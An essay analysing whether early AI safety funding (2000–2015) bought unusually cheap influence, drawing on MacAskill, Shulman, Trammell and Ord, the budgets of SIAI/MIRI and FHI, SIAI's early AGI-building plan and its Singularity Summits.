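# Early AI Safety Work, 2000 to 2015: How Much Influence It Had for Its Cost

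## What it means for a period to offer cheap influence

AI safety is work to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophe. Governments, universities and the largest AI companies now take part in it, but between about 2000 and 2015 it belonged to a few small organisations, some writers and a handful of donors. Even in 2014, they spent only about two million dollars a year between them. That spending seems to have had considerable effects. For example, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* credits early writing about AI doom with inspiring Sam Altman to found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Stories like this encourage the broader claim that the period was a bargain, meaning that a given sum or year of work could do far more good then than it could later. Whether that is true matters to anyone choosing today between an obscure cause and a crowded one.

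In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which at first aimed to build a safe advanced AI. It later turned to the dangers of such systems, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky wrote for a growing readership on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, a site he started in 2009. In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Its early investors included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, who also gave money to SIAI, and Google bought the company in 2014. The charity evaluator GiveWell reviewed SIAI in 2012 and declined to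 recommend it to donors. MIRI spent 2013 to 2015 on mathematical research. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new charity that Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark helped found, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico, and a grants programme funded by Elon Musk followed. That December Sam Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI.

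In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Richard Ngo (2025) dates a first wave, "a little arbitrarily", from 2005 to 2013, when people at FHI and on LessWrong were mostly working out what to think. In a second wave, which he says included *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI, they tried to act on those ideas. So the period's money and labour produced ideas and attracted readers early on, and built institutions towards the end.

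### Influentialness

A period offers cheap influence when it has high *influentialness*, a term from the philosopher William MacAskill. *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill, 2020) defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

He wanted the concept in order to answer whether altruists should spend now or invest and let someone spend later. Money that grows at 5% a year after inflation becomes about 17,000 times as large in 200 years, so spending now beats waiting that long only if now is an unusually good time to spend. Over a decade, the advantage needed is far smaller. At the same rate, $100,000 that a donor held back in 2005 would have become about $163,000 by 2015. A donor in 2005 therefore had reason to spend at once only if a dollar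 could do more than about 1.6 times as much good then as in 2015. People who call the early years cheap usually have a much larger multiple in mind.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) gives an earlier version of the definition. He asks which of two altruists, living at different times, you would rather give one more unit of resources, on condition that the recipient spends it on direct work. His unit is a megajoule of stored energy, which might come as grain in the past and as oil today. The altruists are longtermists, people who care above all about how the very long-run future goes.

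Whether a period offered cheap influence depends on what someone could have done then, whether or not they did it. MacAskill imagines a person in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and had the chance to talk him out of politics, but didn't take it. In MacAskill's sense, that person was highly influential, even though they didn't change history. By the same reasoning, a superb grant that a donor declined to make is as good evidence of cheap influence as one that a donor made.

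How influential a time is also depends on what people know and which opportunities are open to them. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole future of the species, but had no way to know it, lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time but had little influence in his sense. A farmer in the Central African Republic cannot use opportunities that exist only for people elsewhere, so MacAskill ranks persons-at-times instead of times. In 2005 very few people knew that SIAI existed, and any chance to gain influence cheaply by supporting it was open only to them.

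The probabilities, however, are the evaluator's own. Suppose you think you have a 60% chance of spending a unit of resources well, and that some later person would have an 80% chance. If spending well is worth 1 and spending badly is worth 0, then by your own estimate it is worth giving up as much as 0.2 units of value to pass the resources on. The same calculation applies when the opportunities themselves may change. If your best option is worth 1, and a later person has an even chance of a best option worth 2 or one worth 0.5, their expected value is 1.25 and waiting is better. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, their expected value is 0.65 and spending now is better.

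Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, points out that when we judge past actions by our own probabilities, we include everything we have learned since, so actions that looked like long shots at the time can look enormously influential to us. Yet MacAskill's case that earlier people had less influence rests on what they did not know. Mogensen suggests imagining that people at the time had tried to do the most good, then using their beliefs to work out which option they would have chosen and ours to work out what that option was worth. This seems right for a donor in 2005, because it gives no credit for a choice that nobody with the evidence of 2005 would have made.

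The last feature, that influentialness excludes investment, is the most awkward for the early AI safety movement. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, and much of what the movement did looks like that. LessWrong, *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference were largely *field building*, the work of bringing people, money and standing into a field rather than answering its research questions. Mogensen doubts that anyone can cleanly separate investment from direct work. MacAskill allows that people in 1600 may have had a good opportunity to shape lasting values, and he seems to count this as direct work even though he counts recruiting altruists as investment. Defining investment as spending for the sake of the distant future does not help, because almost everything a longtermist thinks worth doing would then be investment.

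MIRI's mathematics was direct work by any definition. If only such work counted, the period might look like a poor use of money even though the benefits of its recruiting were worth many times what it cost. It makes more sense to count field building too, label it as such, and judge both kinds of spending by whether the money would have done more good later. Mogensen similarly argues that when direct spending does more good each decade, this supports saving only if the good done by saving has not grown as fast.

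### Crowding, and why an empty field might be cheap

Philip Trammell, an economist, has built a model of when philanthropists should spend. As MacAskill summarises it, the good one does in a period depends on the amount of resources that go in, on how quickly their returns diminish, and on a scale factor for how good the opportunities of the period are. Trammell uses the form that economists normally use for diminishing returns, which in symbols looks like this:

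V = s · x^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here x is spending, s is the scale factor and η sets how fast returns fall off. (When η equals 1, the formula becomes V = s · log x.) An extra dollar is worth s / x^η.

MacAskill identifies influentialness with s. But a donor with one more dollar to give cares about s / x^η, which can be high because the opportunities are very good (high s) or because few resources are going to them (low x). His 2019 wording covers both, since it refers to one *additional* unit. The distinction matters because the second kind of cheapness disappears once other donors arrive. This effect is called *crowding*, the fall in the value of an extra dollar or worker as more of them enter a field.

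Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concludes that on standard assumptions patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances rather than spend them early. The exception is a hinge, which the abstract of his talk *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history* (2020) describes as a time with high-impact opportunities that will soon vanish. So to justify early spending, an opportunity must have been both good and about to disappear.

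Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk who had worked at MIRI, focused on crowding in a long reply to MacAskill in 2019. He distinguished how much gets decided in a period (its *total importance*) from how much one more person or dollar can change, since words like "important" can mean either. The second can be at its highest when almost nobody is trying. MacAskill had already drawn part of this contrast. He wrote that the twentieth century may have been a bigger deal than the seventeenth, but that the seventeenth had a fifth as many people, so a single altruist might have counted for more.

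Shulman used AI safety as an example, arguing that founding such a field does far more good per person than enlarging it by 1% once it exists. He compared this to the eradication of smallpox, which brought far higher returns than the health programmes donors choose among in today's more crowded field. He also drew a parallel with finance, where an asset can pay unusually high returns only until investors generally agree that it does.

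If η equals 1 and s stays constant, doubling the spending in a field does the same amount of good whatever the field's starting size. A $100,000 gift that doubles a $100,000 field then does as much good as a $100 million gift that doubles a $100 million field, so each early dollar does a thousand times as much good as a late one.

That figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. MacAskill replied that most projects have fixed costs and economies of scale, so he would expect returns to follow an S-curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. A field with a few researchers and no standing in universities may well be on the first flat stretch, where an extra dollar buys almost nothing. He strongly agreed with Shulman about founding fields, but added that there will presumably be more fields to found in future, so an altruist who waits will still have opportunities of that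 kind. He also granted that he had left an argument for Shulman's side off his own list, which implies that a period when concern for the long-run future is very low but not zero is promising for the few people who have it.

### Who could have known

People can't take advantage of a neglected field if they don't know it exists, and the two men disagreed outright on this point. In his 2019 post, MacAskill gives growing knowledge as the main reason influence has risen over the centuries. Someone in 1600 had no concept of expected value and no idea how long humanity might last. MacAskill wrote that much the same was true in 1900, and even in 1990, "before people became aware of risks around AI".

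Shulman disputed the last example. Alan Turing, John von Neumann, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky had all discussed AGI and global disaster in the early days of computing. He argued that a movement trying to list the ways humanity might end would have come across the idea and could have started on the theory decades sooner. He thought it quite plausible that, even without hindsight, 1960 was a much better time than the present for one more altruist to work on such risks, because so few people were working in the relevant fields.

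The record supports him on the narrow point. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, an online history of AI safety, notes that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people might not know when to turn off a machine until it was too late. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge named human extinction as a possible result. But as late as 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees, himself worried about catastrophe, placed Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or beyond it. So although the idea was in print, a careful reader still had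 reason to wonder whether it deserved money.

MacAskill replied that his original claim was at least too strong and probably just wrong. He still doubted that someone in the 1950s would have picked out AI as *the* thing to work on, and pointed out that the futurists of the Foresight Institute had settled on nanotechnology in the late 1980s. His 2020 chapter makes a different argument. It acknowledges in a footnote that Turing and Good saw the risk, but says that there was little anyone could do about misaligned AI some decades ago, and that only the success of *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks, showed what form technical safety work should take.

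For the years from 2000 to 2015, the serious doubt is the second one, whether people knew what to do. They clearly knew of the danger, since they founded institutes to deal with it. Shulman noted that no longtermist community existed in 1960, so any estimate of what one could have achieved then depends on what sort of community we imagine. After 2000 we don't need to imagine one. But it was still hard to know what to do, because anyone who funded research in 2005 was funding work on machines whose design nobody knew. Neural networks took off in 2012, and Burden et al. describe the safety work from before 2014 as largely theoretical, with experiments becoming common only once researchers could see what advanced AI might look like.

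MacAskill and Shulman disagreed, but they relied on much the same list of factors that affect influence per unit of resources. Influence is greater when more pivotal moments are within reach, when more depends on those moments, and when people know more about how to affect them. A larger population, more spending by others on the long-run future, and a higher chance that an earlier event has permanently settled the outcome all reduce it. MacAskill added that without any knowledge or any pivotal moments, influence is zero however small the population.

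Most of the factors on this list changed little over these fifteen years. World population grew by about a fifth, and the future of AI remained unsettled. Knowledge and spending did change. Each year brought a clearer view of what AI systems would be like, which favoured giving later, but also more people and money, especially towards the end, which favoured giving earlier. Whether 2005 was a better time to give than 2015 depends on whether knowledge or spending changed faster. General arguments can't settle that, so we have to look at what particular people bought and how much they paid.

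### Large, good, foreseeable

Expected good is a single number, but it depends on whether the effect was large, whether it was good, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. Accounts of the early movement often conflate these three judgements.

The size of an action's influence depends on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the action. If another philosopher would have written much the same book two years later, the effect of Bostrom's book was a two-year head start, not everything that followed.

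Whether influence is good is a separate question from how large it is, and large influence can do great harm. Ngo observes that a failed start-up merely goes bust, whereas people who try to shape a technology or its regulation can do harm on the same scale as good. One harm he can imagine AI safety causing is a massive acceleration of AI. If early writing about AI risk did lead Altman to found OpenAI, the writing had a large effect, but we still wouldn't know whether it made the world safer.

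Smallpox eradication shows why foresight has to be considered separately from the size of the returns. Shulman cites it as proof of how much early money in a field can do. MacAskill, citing the same campaign, writes that the opportunities of the 1970s turned out to be enormous, but that the long record of failed aid suggests altruists at the time had no reliable way to identify them. Both can be right, because the returns were huge even though a donor in 1970 could not have counted on them.

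Hindsight and survivorship bias the answers to all three questions, mostly in the movement's favour. *Turning risk appetite into impact*, an essay on science funding, praises Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation, who staked almost all his money on a field so new that it had no name until he called it "molecular biology" in 1938. For years he had little to show for it. We hear this story because the field flourished. Nobody writes essays about funders who were just as bold about fields that came to nothing. Suppose that in 2005 there were twenty fringe causes, each about as plausible as AI risk, and that one of them later proved important. Then influence over that cause cost twenty grants, because nobody could have known in advance which one to fund. The cost of early influence on AI safety should therefore include money spent on other fringe causes, such as the Foresight Institute's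 work on nanotechnology.

People also tend to assign credit in hindsight. After a person or company becomes powerful, they look for what shaped it and find a blog post or a dinner. They seldom find the other influences that would have produced the same result, so they overestimate the effect of the one they found.

Bias is harder to see in judgments of whether the influence was good. The people best placed to tell the field's history often stayed in it or did well out of it, while those who came to think the whole effort was a mistake had less reason to write about it. MacAskill says that people who want the world to take extinction risk more seriously may unintentionally overstate the case for acting on it, and that bias applies here too. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would be left to count the harm if the early movement had helped cause a catastrophe that killed everyone.

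Foresight is the hardest of these to judge in retrospect. Once it became easy to see, after 2012, that AI would matter, people had trouble recalling how a bet on it had looked beforehand. Mogensen's rule helps, but applying it requires knowing what people believed at the time, and memories collected afterwards are poor evidence of that. A refusal with stated reasons, or a forecast published before the result was known, is much better evidence. In 2012 GiveWell published its reasons for refusing, but most of the people who said yes in those years left much less of a record.

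## How little was spent before 2015, and what that implies

Before 2015, nearly all the money in AI safety went through SIAI and FHI, and enough of their accounts survive to estimate how much was spent. For most of that period, the whole field spent less in a year than one senior AI researcher can earn in a year today.

### The Singularity Institute's accounts

In 2011 a LessWrong reader reviewed SIAI's tax returns in *SIAI An Examination*. From 2002 to 2004 the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants, and at the end of 2004 it had about $32,000. Bigger gifts began in the winter of 2005–06, when Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 of other people's donations, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000 and two other donors together gave $198,000. In 2009 SIAI received about $632,000 but lost $119,000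 to theft.

Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of GiveWell, interviewed SIAI's staff early in 2011 and noted that SIAI was spending about $500,000 a year. Four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. SIAI had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, had just joined another donor, Edwin Evans, in offering to match up to $125,000 in donations.

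ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, compiled from tax filings, has yearly figures from 2010 onwards:

| Year | Income | Of which donations | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $915,000 | $756,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $664,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,006,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $1,329,000 | $702,000 |
| 2014 | $1,128,000 | $1,238,000 | $948,000 |
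| 2015 | $1,659,000 | $1,584,000 | $1,653,000 |

(Donations exceed income in 2014 because the institute lost money on assets it sold.)

The fall in spending in 2013 probably doesn't mean that safety work shrank. Until 2012 the institute ran a large annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which it then sold. Its income from events and services dropped from $295,000 in 2012 to about $1,200 in 2013, and its conference costs presumably ended too. So the totals for 2010 to 2012 overstate what it spent on AI safety work.

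SIAI, later renamed MIRI, spent $6.2 million over these six years. In 2024 alone it spent $6.5 million, and it paid Yudkowsky about $600,000, nearly as much as the entire institute spent in 2010.

A few people supplied much of the early money. In *Transparency and Financials*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute lists the twelve donors who have each given it at least $500,000 since 2000. They include Tallinn, Evans, Thiel's foundation and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency developer. McCaleb's gift of $500,000 in XRP in early 2014 was about 40% of that year's donations. With so few donors, one person's decision could change the institute's budget by a third or more.

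Yudkowsky, though hardly a neutral judge, already thought in 2011 that SIAI received far too little money. He defended his salary in the comments on *SIAI An Examination* and added that giving SIAI less than a million dollars a year "would predictably look pretty stupid in retrospect".

### Oxford, and the field as a whole

FHI had more money but for years spent little of it on AI. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years, and that they worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012.

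The sums Sandberg lists total a little over £4 million between 2005 and 2016. About 60% came from the Oxford Martin School, a body within the university funded by the donor James Martin. Private donors gave about 20%, and the insurer Amlin gave the remaining 20% for research on risk in the insurance industry. Researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics just to bring in funding.

By the spring of 2014 FHI had a budget of about £700,000 and a staff of twelve, nine of them researchers, according to *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014), an interview with the institute's manager. A researcher cost at least about £55,000 a year, or £77,000 with travel, workshops and support. Ó hÉigeartaigh was also helping to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Tallinn had launched with £60,000. FHI grew slowly even after AI safety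 became fashionable, and it was still spending only about £1 million a year when Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave it a grant (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

Seb Farquhar, writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism, made the standard estimate of the field's total spending, and AI Impacts also published it as *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He put spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. MIRI and FHI accounted for almost all of the 2014 total. By 2016 more than fifty organisations had some kind of safety programme.

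Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce the risk of superintelligent machines wiping people out. For organisations that also did other work, he estimated the share spent on AI. He counted money when people did the work, not when a donor announced the grant, so the grants that followed Musk's $10 million gift in 2015 appear in his figures only from 2016. For companies, he guessed how much time researchers spent on safety and assumed each full-time researcher cost $300,000 a year. He left out mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software, some of which may turn out to matter.

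His figure for MIRI in 2014, $950,000, matches the tax return almost exactly. For FHI he counted $800,000, about two-thirds of the budget that Ó hÉigeartaigh gave. Counting FHI's whole budget would bring the 2014 total to about $2.1 million. His numbers for companies are much less reliable. They include $150,000 for OpenAI in 2015, although the company was founded that December. He also warned that a researcher who moved from a charity to OpenAI could cost roughly ten times as much without doing ten times as much work, so the growth in spending overstates the growth in research.

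By comparison, the largest funder in 2025, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave about $400 million to AI safety that year. Together, the main philanthropic funders gave roughly $550 million, and they expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Some of the grants also cover several years of work.

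Staff numbers grew about sixtyfold between 2014 and 2025, while spending grew about three-hundredfold, so a given sum supported about five times as many staff in 2014. MIRI's 2014 payroll would have covered about six people, and FHI had twelve, for a total of eighteen. In 2025 about 1,100 people worked at AI safety organisations, some 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The 2025 count misses people in universities who work on safety without saying so, and it includes some at broad institutes who spend only part of their time on it.

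### What an early dollar was worth

Suppose that value grows with the logarithm of spending. An extra dollar is then worth s divided by the field's spending, where s is the quality of the opportunities. If s was the same in 2014 as in 2025, an extra dollar in 2014 did about 314 times as much good as one in 2025 (550 / 1.75).

A donor in 2014 could have invested the dollar instead. At 8% a year, or about 5% after inflation, it would have grown to $2.33 by 2025. Dividing 314 by 2.33 gives 135, so giving in 2014 did about 135 times as much good as investing and giving in 2025. For waiting to do more good, either the investment would have had to return about 69% a year for eleven years, or s would have had to rise more than 135-fold. Some early investments in technology companies and cryptocurrencies did grow that fast, but nobody could have counted on it.

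This result applies only to a small gift, because each added dollar does less good as a gift grows. By the same formula, a $10 million gift in 2014 would have done only a third as much good per dollar as the first extra dollar, though it would still have beaten investing by a factor of about 46. So if early AI safety work was a bargain, only a few million dollars could have done nearly as much good per dollar as the first.

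The figure of 135 also depends heavily on η. If η is 0.5, so that returns diminish more slowly, the ratio of 314 falls to 18 and the advantage over investing to less than 8. An advantage of 8 would still be a good reason to give early, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold differences one can get by comparing field sizes directly.

A worse problem is that, under the logarithmic model, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as spending approaches zero. This implies that the best time to fund AI safety would have been before there was anyone to hire or any institute to fund. MacAskill's S-curve avoids that result because fixed costs make it flat at first.

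A simple curve of this kind makes an extra dollar worth s · x / (x² + F²). Here F is the level of spending at which an extra dollar does the most good. Below F, each dollar makes the next one more useful. Well above it, the curve behaves like the logarithm. The choice of F changes the answer completely:

| Level of spending at which an extra dollar does most good (F) | A 2014 dollar compared with a 2025 dollar | Giving in 2014 compared with investing until 2025 |
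|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain logarithm) | 314 times | 135 times |
| $1 million a year | 237 times | 102 times |
| $10 million a year | 9.3 times | 4 times |
| $30 million a year | 1.07 times | 0.46 times |

For a donor in 2014, the break-even point between investing the money and giving it at once was around $20 million a year. Investing was better if AI safety needed more than that before it worked well, and giving at once was far better if it needed only a million or two.

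Late in 2012 FHI advertised a post and found four applicants it wanted, but could afford only one. A year of research by any of the other three would have cost about £77,000. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought FHI could use another £600,000 well, mostly on staff, and that finding the right people would become a serious constraint only if it received something like £2 million at short notice. He was making the case for his own institute, and Beckstead, who interviewed him, also worked there and warned readers that his own view might be biased. Even so, the fact that FHI couldn't afford people it wanted to hire is decent evidence that it had got past the flat part of the curve, where extra money achieves little.

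By contrast, when Karnofsky asked SIAI in 2011 whether much more money would let it do much more, its staff replied that they had no immediate plans for more funding. They were still laying the groundwork, and thought that a project to build a safe AI might later cost several million dollars a year. An extra dollar for SIAI in early 2011 would mostly have gone into reserves. The two halves of the field may therefore have differed in how much influence an extra dollar would buy, and a donor who wanted to buy influence cheaply had to know which half would make better use of the money.

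Later funding can also run into limits. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £13.3 million, but the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity to handle hiring and later froze it. FHI never spent a large part of the grant, so the marginal pound in it was worth close to nothing.

But the S-curve here is drawn for each year separately, so it can understate the value of early donations. Once somebody has paid the fixed cost of an institute, or made a subject respectable, later donors don't have to do so again. Depending on what it buys, an early dollar might achieve little in its own year and still make every later dollar more useful.

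### Ord's case for recruiting first and researching later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, asked when people should do the various kinds of work that reduce existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. He found one reason to wait and four reasons to start early.

The reason to wait is *nearsightedness*. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe. She might later learn that another risk mattered more, that she had chosen the wrong part of the AI problem, that she should have worked on regulation instead, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. She couldn't be blamed for failing to foresee this, but by starting so early she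 took an unnecessary risk.

The first reason to start early is *course setting*. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. The second is *self-improvement*, such as getting an education or making an organisation run better. The earlier this happens, the longer it pays off, provided the gains last and are easy to maintain.

The third is *growth*. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits bring in more recruits. He expected the movement to grow by double-digit percentages each year until it had reached most of the people who would readily join. He also saw reasons to go slowly, since rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

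The fourth is *serial depth*. Some research may need a long series of steps that extra workers can't do in parallel, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. Ord was least sure of this one. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, which is too short to justify starting decades ahead.

He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most direct research for later decades. Money, advocates and political influence are safe to build early because they can be used on whatever problem proves important. He made exceptions for early research that tests whether a risk is real, wins academic respect or gives a movement something to show its supporters. But most of the value of that research would come from the growth or better direction it produced.

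Ord also suggested that direct research done early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. These are rough figures that Ord considered plausible but did not measure.

The worked example uses the good done by one dollar spent in 2025 as its unit. A dollar invested in 2014 is worth 2.33. With plain logarithmic returns, a dollar of research in 2014 would be worth 314, and Ord's discount of nine-tenths cuts that to 31, which is still about 13 times as good as investing. But if returns follow an S-curve that is steepest at $10 million a year, the research is worth only 0.93, and investing is about two and a half times as good. So nearsightedness alone doesn't overturn the case for early research, but together with fixed costs it can.

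The recruits and donations that early spending on growth brings in arrive later, when the field is bigger and crowding reduces their value too. Suppose that a dollar of recruiting in 2014 brought in ten more dollars. Multiplying 314 by ten to value that dollar would double-count the small size of the early field. If people spent the ten dollars in 2025, they would be worth 10 late dollars, which beats investing but is less than the 31 from research. If people spent them in 2016, when the field was still spending only $6.6 million, they would be worth about 840.

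So the return on field building depends heavily on how quickly it works. Ord's hundredfold return would be worth 100 units even if all of it arrived in 2025, more than three times the value of the research. But these returns count only if the extra people and money would not have come anyway. AI safety grew about three-hundredfold in eleven years, while AI became much more prominent, and much of that growth might have happened without any early recruiting.

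### If AI arrives sooner than Ord expected

Ord's advice depended on there being plenty of time. He cited a recent FHI survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. Among respondents ranked in the top 100 AI researchers, the median was 2050. He took this to mean that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away.

By 2026 those dates looked late, because AI had advanced much faster than the survey implied and many people in the field expected human-level systems within a few years. Anyone who had followed Ord's plan exactly would have switched to direct research in about 2024, with perhaps only a few years left to do it.

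Shorter timelines weaken the argument for growth the most, because growth compounds. Between 2010 and 2025 the number of people in technical AI safety rose by about 21% a year. At that rate one recruit becomes about 300 people after thirty years, but only 17 after fifteen, so halving the time available removes about 94% of the eventual gain. Ord expected growth to level off at some point, which would make the loss smaller. Shorter timelines also weaken the argument for investing, but less so, because investments compound more slowly.

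Serial depth, the reason Ord trusted least, becomes more important when the field has less time. If some safety research really does need ten years of steps in sequence, a field with thirty years can wait twenty before starting, but a field with twelve has to start almost at once, because no amount of money at the end would make up for a late start.

The effect on nearsightedness is less clear. A threat fifteen years away should be easier to foresee than one thirty years away, which makes early research look better than Ord thought. But researchers in 2014 needed to know what kind of machine was coming, and their ability to predict that depended only partly on how soon it would arrive. Farquhar noted that MIRI's 2014 research agenda put little emphasis on deep learning, the method that produced the advanced systems of the following decade. The people closest to the problem had far less time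 than the survey suggested, and they still couldn't tell what form it would take. So the faster arrival of AI counts against delaying research for decades, but it doesn't show that Ord's discount was wrong.

In 2026 a moderator of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money, shared Ord's twelve-year-old essay again, along with a poll. She asked whether the movement had allocated its resources correctly in the decade after he wrote it, or should have put more into increasing its funding, power, general expertise and size. One reader was reluctant to second-guess a marked success, but thought the movement still had too little talent and power for the problems it had taken on, and had repeatedly taken people and money away from projects that were helping it grow. Another wanted it to learn from the School for Moral Ambition,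 which persuades students to choose meaningful careers over well-paid ones. A third thought that people who expect AI very soon had more influence on the discussion than their forecasts deserved. If that reader is right and there are decades left, much of Ord's advice still applies.

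## The Singularity Institute and LessWrong, 2000–2012

For years before Ord wrote, SIAI had been producing the kind of growth he recommended, though mostly while trying to do something else. When Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the institute in July 2000, they wanted to build a superhuman AI themselves, and soon. They never came close, but the institute published a great deal of free writing, and some of its readers went on to work in AI safety or fund it.

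### A plan to build the AI

Yudkowsky had been writing since 1996 about the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people begin to design even smarter ones. He wanted to reach it quickly, and on 1 January 2000, when he was twenty, he sent a "Plan to Singularity" to several mailing lists. Timelines records that the Singularity Institute's tax forms up to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

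At first he saw little danger in this, because he expected a mind far more intelligent than ours to work out what was right and act on it. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. "Creating Friendly AI", a book-length design he published in June 2001, proposed that an AI should treat its goals as provisional and take its programmers' corrections as evidence of what the goals ought to be. In 2004 he added "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", the idea that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

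The engineering went badly. In 2001 SIAI launched Flare, a programming language meant to help write such an AI, but cancelled it by 2003. In 2008, although it feared badly designed AGI, SIAI gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by Ben Goertzel, who was also SIAI's director of research. The institute later lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

SIAI's stated aims broadened over time. In 2007 it added fostering a research community, and in 2010 it added improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology in general. But even in 2013, after it changed its name, its mission still included building the AI "as necessary".

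In 2026 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to LessWrong, argued that this had been bad strategy. He was replying to Richard Ngo, who had praised the clarity of the early rationalists, the people who gathered around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. Dai said that part of this supposed clarity was a plan for a small team, with perhaps a single philosopher, to build an AI that would improve itself without limit. He took the plan as a sign that people in general, MIRI included, are very bad at strategy and philosophy. He had criticised it years earlier, when most of LessWrong supported it.

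Dai believed that MIRI still held to the plan in 2016, and Ngo asked him for evidence. Dai cited MIRI's statement of the plan from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and a former employee who had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI had largely moved from an AI that would carry out humanity's wishes to a more limited one, built for a single decisive task. In his follow-up essay, *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that, as he understands it, MIRI did try to justify building AGI itself, and he refers readers to Dai's comment for details.

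Ngo's main reply, though, was that the plan failed gracefully. Its first step was to understand intelligent agents mathematically, before anyone spent large sums on systems they didn't understand. If the mathematics didn't work out, nobody would build anything, and if it did, the researchers would be much less confused and could reconsider the rest of the plan.

This is a fair defence of MIRI's later mathematics, but not of Flare or OpenCog, which skipped the first step and did no harm mainly because they were small and didn't work. A plan that fails without doing harm can still be a poor use of money. SIAI spent its first decade on an AI that it had no realistic prospect of building, so any case that its donors got a bargain has to rest on the people it attracted.

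### The Summits

SIAI's most visible way of attracting them was its annual conference. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, the institute founded it with Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose books predicted that the Singularity would come within decades and be wonderful. The first Summit took place at Stanford in May 2006. A Summit usually had about 25 speakers over two days and an audience of more than 800.

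The speakers were far more eminent than anyone on SIAI's staff. Douglas Hofstadter and Nick Bostrom spoke in 2006, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig in 2007, and David Chalmers in 2009. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they founded DeepMind, and Hassabis met Thiel there. Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark spoke in 2011 and later helped found the Future of Life Institute.

A list like this is limited evidence of the Summit's influence. Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, appeared in 2012 on a panel of young people who had received fellowships from Thiel, but that doesn't mean the Summit drew him into AI safety. Most of the programme was about other subjects. Only two or three of the seventeen sessions in 2012 had titles that suggested a talk on the dangers or timing of AI, and the speakers included Steven Pinker on violence and Temple Grandin on how different people think.

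Singularity University, a separate organisation, bought the Summit but didn't carry on the original tradition. One supporter, Joshua Fox, welcomed the sale because he thought the event had always been "off-topic" for the institute. The Summits brought SIAI together with wealthy and well-known people, which mattered a great deal in a few cases. But the Summits, with an audience of 800, were probably much less effective than the writing at persuading people to work on AI safety.

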